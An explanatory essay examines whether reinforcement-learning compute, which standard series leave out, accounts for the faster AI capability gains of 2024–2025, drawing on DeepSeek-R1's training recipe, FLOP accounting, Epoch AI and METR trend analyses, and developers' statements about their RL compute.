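# Reinforcement learning compute as an uncounted input to the AI capability gains of 2024 and 2025

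## Reinforcement learning after pre-training, and how an uncounted input distorts measured returns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Until recently, nearly all training computation went into pre-training, in which the model gradually gets better at predicting the next token as it works through a very large body of text. Researchers who wanted to relate progress to effort therefore had an obvious measure of effort in the number of arithmetic operations used for pre-training.

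In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. After pre-training, o1 went through a second stage of training called reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's chart shows that o1's successor, o3, used ten times as much training compute, and other developers took the same approach. Benchmark scores rose faster over this period, while the usual measure of input grew at about its old pace. Either developers had become better at turning compute into capability, or they were using a kind of compute that the usual measure leaves out, or quite possibly both.

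### From base model to reasoning model

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of the fuller descriptions of the process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had finished pre-training. They fine-tuned it on a few thousand hand-picked examples of readable reasoning, again training it to predict the next token, and then ran a first round of RL. Next they had the model generate a large set of answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned again on a mixture that included ordinary writing. A second round of RL, 1,700 steps long, aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct reasoning. All the training after the base model is called post-training.

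Another DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, shows the distortion more clearly. DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning and applied RL directly to the base model for 10,400 steps. Average accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Pre-training was the same for both scores, so anyone who measures input by pre-training compute would record a gain of 62 percentage points from no additional input, and would be tempted to credit it to a better method. The example is narrow, since R1-Zero wrote poorly and mixed English with Chinese. Its answers also became much longer over the course of training, which requires more compute at inference.

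### One problem, sixteen attempts

DeepSeek published a sample of R1-Zero's work on this problem: for a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, which a computer program can check. Suppose the problem comes up during training.

The model writes sixteen complete attempts, called rollouts, which differ because each token is chosen with a little randomness. Each attempt can run to 32,768 tokens, a limit that DeepSeek doubled late in R1-Zero's training. In the attempt that DeepSeek prints, the model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, then stops and starts again. Only some of the sixteen attempts will end at the right expression.

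The grader then scores each attempt. For mathematics, it is a program that compares only the final answer, not the reasoning, with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The arithmetic below omits it, which changes nothing as long as all sixteen attempts get the format right.) For programming problems, the grader runs the code against tests, and for open-ended requests, a second model scores the response.

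DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then converts each rollout's score into a relative one by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The weight update makes the tokens of the four correct attempts more probable and those of the twelve wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these values. A cap limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy. Each training step covers 32 problems, or 512 rollouts, and the next step starts with slightly different weights.

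If all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem and the compute is wasted. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks, and several said that a task should yield at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The supply of tasks of the right difficulty therefore limits how useful RL compute is, which is one reason developers pay for tasks.

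For tasks outside mathematics, the model usually needs a software setting to act in, called the environment. Barber and Denain give the example of a code repository frozen while some of its tests fail. The task is to fix the bug, the environment supplies the files and tools, and the grader reruns the tests. The rest of the training step works as it does for mathematics.

### Counting the computation

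In DeepSeek's recipe, the model writes 512 long attempts for each training step, which takes a lot of compute. If every attempt reached the length limit, one step would involve nearly 17 million tokens, though typical attempts were shorter.

The standard unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process one token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about 4 FLOP more per parameter. This gives the standard rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Estimation*, the methods page for the research institute Epoch AI's widely used database of AI models, gives training compute as 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. In a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active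 ones count.

RL needs a slightly bigger coefficient, because the model has to write the text before it can train on it. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) charges 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for the update, which makes 8. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, put small chess-playing models through all the stages and added another 2 for running the reference copy, which makes 10. With these coefficients one can put the stages into a single sum, as *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) does. Leaving aside a term for ordinary training text mixed into the RL stage, the formula is

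total compute = 6N × (pre-training tokens + mid-training tokens) + 8N × rollout tokens

where N is the number of parameters and mid-training is a stage of further text training between pre-training and RL.

The choice among 6, 8 and 10 can matter less than uncertainty about the number of tokens. In an analysis of how far reasoning training can scale, Epoch AI estimated the compute used in the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The stage ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that comes to about 460 million tokens, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A coefficient of 10 would give a bit over 6 × 10^19. But the 10,000 tokens were a guess, read off the middle of a graph, and a true average of 3,000 or 20,000 would change the estimate more than switching the coefficient from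 6 to 10.

When nobody has published token counts, a second method estimates compute by multiplying the hours of chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that peak the run achieved. Epoch AI's methods page gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Utilisation is lower in RL, partly because RL spends much of its time generating text, which keeps chips less busy than training does. RL also has to coordinate two jobs. In a common arrangement, some processors generate rollouts while others update the weights, and either group may end up waiting for the other.

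It is hard to say how much lower utilisation is during RL than during pre-training, and the difference greatly affects compute estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on Nvidia's figure of 140,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 30%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 5–20% for RL in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix. At 5%, the same chip-hours yield 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and at 1% only 5 × 10^21. So even when a developer reports its GPU-hours accurately, the FLOP can remain uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

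Neither method measures the compute used for grading very well. A grading model uses compute of its own, and code tests run mostly on ordinary processors. DeepSeek's engineers found rule-based grading slow enough that they ran it alongside other work.

### The remainder

Returns, in the sense that matters here, are capability gained per unit of measured input. The word "measured" carries most of the weight.

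Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the calculation in its plainest form. They combine many benchmarks into one capability score C for each model and relate it to training compute F:

C = k · log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute. They estimate it within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where the training recipe stays fixed and only the scale changes. They then subtract k · log F from each model's score and read the remainder, b, as algorithmic quality. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year. That is equivalent to needing about six times less compute each year for the same capability, though the range across the three families runs from no reduction to a fifty-fold reduction.

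Nobody observes b. It is a remainder, much like the productivity residual that economists obtain when they subtract the growth of capital and labour from the growth of output, and it absorbs whatever the measured input omits. Suppose capability also depends on RL compute R, through some rising function g:

C = k · log F + g(R) + b

The claim under examination is that an analyst who leaves out RL compute (R) will compute b + g(R) and report it as b. If RL compute grew quickly in 2024 and 2025 and nobody counted it, some of the apparent rise in returns came from the added compute.

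Only growth in R biases the trend. An RL stage that stayed the same size from one generation of models to the next would add a constant to b without changing b's yearly rise. The size of the bias depends on g, which people disagree about. If RL FLOPs are simply added to pre-training FLOPs, a small RL stage barely changes the logarithm of the total. If RL has its own curve, a tenfold increase in RL compute could matter a great deal even from a tiny base. Epoch AI argues in an essay on compute-based policy that different stages turn compute into capability at different rates, which counts against simply adding the FLOPs.

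To avoid a similar problem, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models (those trained on another model's outputs) from the calculation, because the scores of such models may depend on compute used elsewhere. They kept reasoning models, which they described as a notable algorithmic improvement. That description is defensible, because someone had to discover that RL on checkable problems works at this scale, and the same compute used with a bad recipe would have produced much smaller gains. But the discovery helps only when a lot of compute is applied, so the gains come partly from the added compute and partly from the better algorithm, and these two contributions cannot be separated in the remainder.

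*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of its estimated efficiency gains in pre-training, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and data. It argues that much of the measured progress may come from growth in compute rather than a steady stream of new ideas. If so, the progress not explained by counted inputs was an unreliable measure of ingenuity even before RL complicated it further.

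### Why the usual series centre on pre-training

Compute estimates leave out RL mostly because pre-training used to account for nearly all training compute and is easy to count. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the customary definition of compute use as the FLOP required to train the final version of a system, which would include RL. But Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, and its test for fine-tuning (the use of a pre-trained model in a distinct phase of training) appears to cover an RL stage too. One Epoch AI trend analysis excluded models fine-tuned from a base model because they are less informative about how pre-training scales. Epoch AI estimates that compute in the resulting series grows about 4.2 times a year.

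Pre-training also has well-tested laws that relate compute to performance. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, criticize the lack of anything comparable for RL, and they report RL compute in GPU-hours. Most importantly, developers publish very little about their RL compute.

Omitted RL compute would be hard to detect even in a careful database. Epoch AI's tightest confidence label allows an error of a factor of three in either direction, and its loosest allows a factor of about 31. An RL stage that used as much compute as pre-training would only double the total, which is well within the tightest range. For some secretive developers, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and it warns against using those estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, which would be circular. The problem is worse for reasoning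 models, because score gains from RL could inflate the estimate of pre-training compute.

### Three kinds of missing input

RL compute in the final run is the narrowest omission and, at least in principle, the easiest to correct. It is measured in the same unit as pre-training compute, and it directly changes the weights of the released model.

Developers also use compute for experiments. Before a final run, they test recipes at smaller scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These are shares of money, and because experiments use chips less efficiently, the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. RL seems to need a lot of experimenting. Khatri and colleagues used more than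 400,000 GPU-hours on a study whose largest single run took 100,000. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 but probably more in development as a whole, given that OpenAI's annual spending on research compute was heading from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. None of this experimental compute goes directly into the released weights, but it shows developers what works, so leaving it out hides how much compute it took to find better methods.

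Developers also spend money on tasks, environments and graders, and this spending has no natural conversion into FLOP. Barber and Denain heard prices of mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, and a task can be used for many rollouts and several generations of models. Adding the dollars to a compute total would make little sense because tasks and compute are complements. More rollouts are largely wasted without tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. A developer that buys better tasks can therefore get more out of the same RL compute, and anyone who counts only FLOP will attribute the difference to a better algorithm.

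## Benchmark trends: how much faster capabilities rose after 2024, and when the change began

Crediting RL compute with any of the rise in returns requires knowing how much faster capabilities rose and when the change began. A single benchmark is little help, because models usually go from failing it to nearly perfect scores within a few years, and often within months. The most useful long series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks using the method that Ho and colleagues used for their capability score C.

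The method works much like marking an exam in which different students answered different questions. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all these values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models from 2022 and 2025 have few tests in common, but models in between took tests that overlap with both, which ties the two ends of the scale together. The fit uses no dates and no compute figures, so nothing in it forces progress to look either steady or sudden. Epoch AI stretches the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has 130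 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

The meaning of a point on this scale depends on the assumption that scores follow an S-curve as skill rises. If they don't, steady improvement could look like acceleration, and no one could detect the error from the record scores alone.

### The bend in April 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, a speed-up by a factor of 1.85. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out. It then fitted a line with one bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend and choosing the one that left the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024.

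A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. The BIC values imply a factor of 5.7 in its favour, which is decent but not conclusive evidence. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 80% of the time on BIC and 90% on AIC. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the true change could be modest or very large.

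The early data are the weakest part of this analysis. Only six of the 17 records came before the bend, and three of those (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG) fall within two months around the start of 2022. Epoch AI usually excludes models released before 2023 but lifted that rule to include them. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG's score runs from 94 to 127, and that 33-point spread is larger than the record's rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Epoch AI advises caution with everything before 2023 but reports that dropping the early models does not change its conclusions much.

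Ho and colleagues also found an acceleration in April 2024 on their own version of the scale, with progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95. This adds only limited support because they used largely the same benchmark collection, and their detection method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when they ran it on artificial data that contained none. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm.

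METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, also provides evidence. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so analysts fit lines to their logarithms. Epoch AI applied its bend-finding method to METR's series and found a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024.

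METR's own figures imply a bigger change. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These numbers depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The update used an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, and on the old suite of 170 the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Remeasurement on the new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both changes make the trend steeper. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the old suite in the range of lengths that mattered most for recent models, so one or two extra successes could move a horizon a lot.

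Progress on these measures probably sped up in 2024. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, and "almost twice as fast" is best taken as a central guess.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Capabilities might have accelerated along a smooth curve the whole time rather than bending upward at one point, in which case there would be no particular date to explain. Epoch AI did not test that possibility in its first analysis, but did in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026).

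The study used four metrics. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several competition and research-level tests, and the fourth was an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. For each metric Epoch AI fitted eight curves:

- a single straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others;
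- a line that could bend once, if the data justified a bend;
- a line with a slight logarithmic upward curve;
- a quadratic;
- a power law;
- an exponential;
- a hyperbola, which shoots off to infinity at a finite date.

More flexible curves usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged all eight by their forecasts. Using expanding-window cross-validation, it fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted the later scores, and recorded the errors. It then added one more observation and repeated this until the data ran out. Before looking at the results, Epoch AI chose errors over the next six months as its main measure. It also prepared the data in four ways. One included only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

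Three metrics accelerated: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. But on any one metric, several of the accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate reanalysis, fits a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a levelling-off curve to METR's newer task suite, and all four match the data almost equally well.

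The success of the separate lines should also be discounted somewhat. They use a label for each model as well as its date, while the other seven curves use only dates. The label would be equally useful whether reasoning training or something else that arrived with the same models caused the acceleration.

### Checkable tasks and the WeirdML exception

Because a program can easily grade mathematics and code, developers can run far more rollouts on these tasks than on open-ended work. If RL drove the acceleration, gains should be largest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI points out that all three accelerating metrics lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, which developers had explicitly targeted, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

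The measured acceleration is mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This fits an RL explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if someone had also measured tasks that are hard to check over the same period. Benchmark builders prefer checkable answers too, so such tasks dominate the record whatever caused the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that attributes the faster pace to the scaling of RL, acknowledges that METR's benchmark covers only coding tasks, on which developers concentrate disproportionately. The essay uses the ECI as a cross-check and finds a similar speed-up, but Ho and colleagues say that their own collection of benchmarks is probably skewed too, towards mathematics and reasoning.

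In Epoch AI's study, only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line gave the best forecasts for it. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent RL training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools.

WeirdML submissions are easy to check, however. *Agentic WeirdML* describes a program that runs each submission and compares its predictions with hidden labels, which produces the kind of score RL can use. If RL explains the exception, it must be because developers had not trained on tasks like these. This is plausible, since the models improved fastest on the kind of work they had been trained on. The exception is also a little hard to reconcile with the idea that longer thinking caused most of the gains, because a model can think at length before each of its five submissions.

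The WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. With so few early points, a real change of slope would be hard to distinguish from noise, and the extra parameters of a two-line model could easily make its forecasts worse even if the two lines were correct. The benchmark also has just 17 tasks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the series has limited power to detect a break. WeirdML is therefore consistent with the RL explanation but adds little support for it. A stronger test would need several more unpractised benchmarks with longer histories.

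### Did the change begin too early?

The fitted bend in the ECI falls five months before OpenAI released the first versions of o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. This timing is the basis for an objection on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI research, that reasoning training cannot have started the faster trend because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other chat models without that training already lie on it.

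Newer data make the objection more serious. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines again and found that the reasoning models' record had risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for the non-reasoning models. But the figure of 6 averages two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best non-reasoning model at the end of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. A year later GPT-4.5 reached 137.6. So the non-reasoning record barely moved for a year and then rose by 11 points in the next, which is not far short of the reasoning models' pace. (The flat year may not have been quite so flat, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide.)

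Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break date is very wide, running from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. It still ends about three weeks before the release of o1-preview, so even allowing for this uncertainty, the interval taken at face value is not consistent with the RL explanation.

A stronger reason to distrust the date is that Epoch AI required the two parts of its line to meet at the bend, which rules out a sudden jump. Its later studies find that reasoning models did bring a jump. A continuous line fitted to a series that jumps upwards must steepen early to reach the higher level in time. On Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines, the reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the others, and the gap widened by about 7.8 points a year. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, the two lines extended backwards cross in February 2024, about seven months before o1-preview. A continuous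 fit could therefore place its bend in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September 2024. Resampling would not expose the problem, since every resample is subject to the same constraint.

Combining two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro may have pulled the estimated date earlier still. Epoch AI's first table has a single entry for the model, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3, which made it the record holder all summer. The September 2026 table lists the versions separately, with a score of only 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the one released in late September. Only three record-setting chat models fall between the bend and o1-preview, so moving one of them by four months could noticeably change the estimate.

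METR's data do not clearly show when the change began. Epoch AI places the bend in October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a visible kink once models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet are included, which would put the change nearer the middle of the year. Korenblit refitted the data with a bend and dated it to early 2024, but found that the bent line fit only slightly better than a straight one and said the result favored a bend without being conclusive. These estimates span most of 2024 and vary too much by method to rule out a cause that arrived in September.

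Still, imprecision does not explain why ordinary chat models improved so quickly during 2024. Some of them may have been trained with more RL than their developers disclosed. A developer could have used RL to train a chat model on programming tasks with automatic tests, without teaching it to reason at length, and users would have noticed only that it wrote better code.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the model most often suspected of early gains from RL. On METR's original tasks its time horizon was about 19 minutes, roughly double the 9 minutes of a GPT-4o version released five months later, although the two models were within a point of each other on the ECI. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes, ahead of o1-preview's 22. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but RL on code would be expected to make a model much stronger at software tasks than its general score predicts.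 Better code in the pre-training data could have the same effect.

This reply is weak because it could be used to explain away almost any early gain. Unless developers publish how much RL went into their 2024 chat models, anyone can attribute an unexplained improvement to training that nobody outside the company saw. The timing may also have an explanation that doesn't involve RL. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals in March 2023, and no model clearly beat it for about a year. Once competitors caught up and began to overtake one another, the record would have started rising again even without RL. On this view, part of the acceleration is the end of a lull, and the slope before April 2024 understates the normal pace.

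The timing objection is therefore partly right. Reasoning models probably don't explain the whole acceleration, because chat models sped up too. But the chat models of early 2025 were still well below the reasoning models. GPT-4.5, for example, was about six points below the reasoning trend for its release date. Something raised reasoning models above the others and kept widening the gap.

### Three changes at once

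The gap left to explain is roughly 7 to 12 points, depending on which growth rate is extrapolated. On Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines, the reasoning trend was at 150 when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, while the non-reasoning trend, extended to the same date, would have reached about 138. About 5 points of this 12-point gap existed when the reasoning trend began, and the other 7 accumulated over the next eleven months. If chat models had instead kept gaining 11 points a year, as they had from February 2024, they would have reached about 142.5, leaving a gap of 7 or 8 points. Both estimates are extrapolations, but they indicate the rough size of the gap.

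An RL stage of constant size could explain the initial jump but not the steeper slope, which requires something that keeps growing or improving from one generation to the next. Either growing RL compute or steadily improving training recipes would be enough to explain the slope.

More computation at the time of answering would also raise benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that its split between reasoning and other models is not clean, because over the same few months developers used more RL after pre-training, models began to produce reasoning tokens, and inference compute grew. These changes are closely connected, as R1-Zero's lengthening answers showed, and benchmark scores reflect their combined effect. Many of the reasoning models in the ECI were scored at high-effort settings, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, while the older chat models answered more or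 less at once.

The three explanations, RL compute, length of reasoning and inference compute, are nearly collinear. o1 had all three, GPT-4o mostly had none, and all three grew together between 2024 and 2025. A regression on release dates would fit about equally well with any of them as the cause, and adding more models from the same period would not help much as long as developers keep increasing all three at once. Separating them requires cases in which one changes while the others stay fixed, such as the same model answering with a short and a long thinking budget, or two training runs that differ only in the amount of RL.

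## What the leading developers have said about their RL compute

The leading developers have disclosed little about their RL compute beyond a few ratios, some charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and remarks at product launches. These are good evidence that RL compute grew very fast in 2024 and 2025, but they give little indication of how large it was. If every developer published its figures, much of the argument about the 2024 acceleration could be settled by calculation.

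### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, plots the model's accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against the compute used in training and, separately, against the compute used to answer. Accuracy rises smoothly in both plots and the compute axes are logarithmic, so multiplying the compute by a given factor brought a broadly similar gain each time. But OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so the plots could look the same whether the RL stage used a thousandth as much compute as pre-training or half as much.

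OpenAI's post on o1 credits the model's improvement to "more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)", treating the two as the same thing. The post also describes a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming, which raised its rating on the competition site Codeforces from 1,673 to 1,807. OpenAI did not say how much compute the extra training took.

At the launch of o3 in April 2025, OpenAI showed a chart of AIME accuracy against training compute for o1 and o3. On the chart, the final version of o3 has ten times the training compute of o1. The presenters did not say whether this meant compute for the RL stage or for all training, and the difference matters a lot.

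Epoch AI concludes that the axis almost certainly shows RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis showed total compute, this model would have had almost no pre-training. Even if o3's total had been 10^27 FLOP, an exceptionally large run for the time, a ten-thousandth of that would be 10^23, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. GPT-4o, which was fully pre-trained, averaged only 12% on the 2024 competition. OpenAI would also have had to train a series of o1 versions on top of barely started pre-training runs, which would be strange. If the axis shows RL compute, the points could be one pre-trained model at successive stages of its RL run.

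OpenAI's written announcement supports this reading but doesn't quite confirm it. OpenAI (2025) described retracing the scaling path of pre-training, "this time in RL", and pushing "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese also pointed to the larger scale of RL in o3. Given these statements, it would be odd to read the tenfold increase as anything other than RL compute, but the explicit claim comes from Epoch AI. Some press coverage has blurred this difference. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* attributes to OpenAI the claim that o3 used ten times as much "reasoning compute", and only afterwards mentions that this is Epoch AI's interpretation of the chart.

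OpenAI's sentence also reports a tenfold increase in inference-time reasoning, which makes the tenfold increase in training compute harder to interpret. During RL the model has to write out every attempt, so longer attempts use more compute. If o3's attempts in training were ten times as long as o1's, the same number of attempts would have used at least ten times the compute. OpenAI may also have run more attempts or trained a larger model. The published ratio is compatible with all of these possibilities, which have different implications for how much the model learned from the extra compute.

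It is also not known outside OpenAI what the company included in its count. Epoch AI points out that developers often fine-tune a reasoning model on written-out solutions as well as using RL, and it is unclear whether "reasoning compute" covers that fine-tuning. The count also may or may not include compute for grading and for experiments before the final run.

### What a ratio without a base can show

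Even a perfectly defined tenfold increase says little about total training compute unless one knows the starting point. Suppose that o1 and o3 had the same amount of pre-training, and let r be o1's RL compute as a fraction of it. Total training compute then rose by a factor of

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

The total rose by about 9% if r was 1%, by a factor of 1.8 if r was 10%, and by a factor of 5.5 if the two stages already used equal compute in o1. OpenAI's disclosure fits all three cases, so an analyst who adds up FLOP could find that the missing RL compute was trivial or that it was most of the input.

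Epoch AI tried to estimate the RL compute of o1 and o3 from models whose developers published more, mainly DeepSeek-R1. It concluded that the RL stage of o1, and most likely that of o3, used less compute than the largest complete training runs of the time, which exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but probably not many orders of magnitude less. This is a reasonable guess, though it depends on o1 resembling other companies' models, which differ in size and training recipe.

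However, the ratio does show that RL compute grew, and that growth can bias the trend in returns. Epoch AI puts o3's release four months after o1's, whereas pre-training compute took a year to grow about fourfold. Unless OpenAI was counting something very different from what its post implies, RL compute was growing far faster than pre-training compute, the input that analysts were tracking.

### Amodei's dollar figures

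In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer than anyone at a leading developer had to giving the absolute scale of RL spending. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He added that companies were working quickly to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

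These sums can be converted into compute using Epoch AI's estimate that pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $6 million, or roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $0.1 million buys 5 × 10^22 FLOP, $1 million buys 5 × 10^23, and $200 million buys 10^26, which is the scale of the largest pre-training runs of the period. RL uses chips less efficiently, so the same money would probably have bought several times less compute.

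Epoch AI could not tell whether Amodei's figures described a particular model or were a general illustration, and anything he said about other companies was presumably a guess based on Anthropic's own experience. He was also arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and the case for those controls is stronger if reasoning models will soon need enormous amounts of compute. This is a reason to be careful with his forecast of billions, but less of a reason to doubt his claim that spending was small at the time. That claim made DeepSeek's achievement look easy to repeat, which helped explain away a rival but did not otherwise clearly help his argument.

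Amodei put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. On a $30 million model, raising the RL budget from $0.1 million to $1 million increases the total by 3%, and no one would expect huge gains from 3% more pre-training. If the figures are roughly right, the growth in combined spending therefore doesn't explain the gains. Either returns to RL compute follow a different curve from returns to pre-training, or the gains came mostly from learning how to do RL properly rather than from the extra spending.

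Amodei's essay separates three sources of progress: training with more compute, making training more efficient, and scaling up something new. He guessed that efficiency improvements reduced the compute needed about fourfold each year, and he listed RL separately, under scaling up something new. Ho and colleagues instead kept reasoning models in their data as an algorithmic improvement. By Amodei's accounting, at least part of what they measured as better algorithms was a new kind of compute, at the early stage when scaling it up brings rapid gains.

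He also limited the claim to "certain select, objectively measurable tasks", such as mathematics and coding competitions, and to similar reasoning. Most of the measured acceleration is also in these areas.

In the essay, Amodei also wrote that models from before the shift to reasoning had only a tiny amount of RL, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained 9–12 months before the essay, in early 2024. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at coding because of a large undisclosed RL stage. It does not rule out a small one, and by Amodei's account a small RL stage could produce large gains.

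### Grok 4 and the meanings of "ten times"

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and said more about the relative size of RL than any of its rivals had. Its predecessor, Grok 3, had a reasoning version that xAI trained with RL. For Grok 4, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs "at pretraining scale", with "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". At the launch xAI also showed a bar chart in which Grok 4 had the same amount of pre-training as Grok 3 and an RL stage about as large again.

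News reports attached the tenfold figure to different things:

- The Information reported that xAI had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.
- *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares all training, and has Grok 4 using over ten times as much processing power as the previous version.
- According to R&D World, Musk said that training had increased tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, making "100 times more training than Grok 2".
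- The same article has xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba crediting the cluster with ten times more RL compute than any rival model had.

Only the first of these claims fits the bar chart. If P is Grok 3's pre-training compute, and Grok 4's RL stage used P, ten times as much as Grok 3's, then Grok 3 used 0.1P on RL and 1.1P in total. Grok 4 used 2P, so total training compute rose by a factor of about 1.8, not ten. Musk's hundredfold figure requires multiplying the increase in pre-training compute by the increase in RL compute, which are separate quantities. Ba's comparison with rivals is impossible to check, and it is hard to see how he could have known, given how little they had published.

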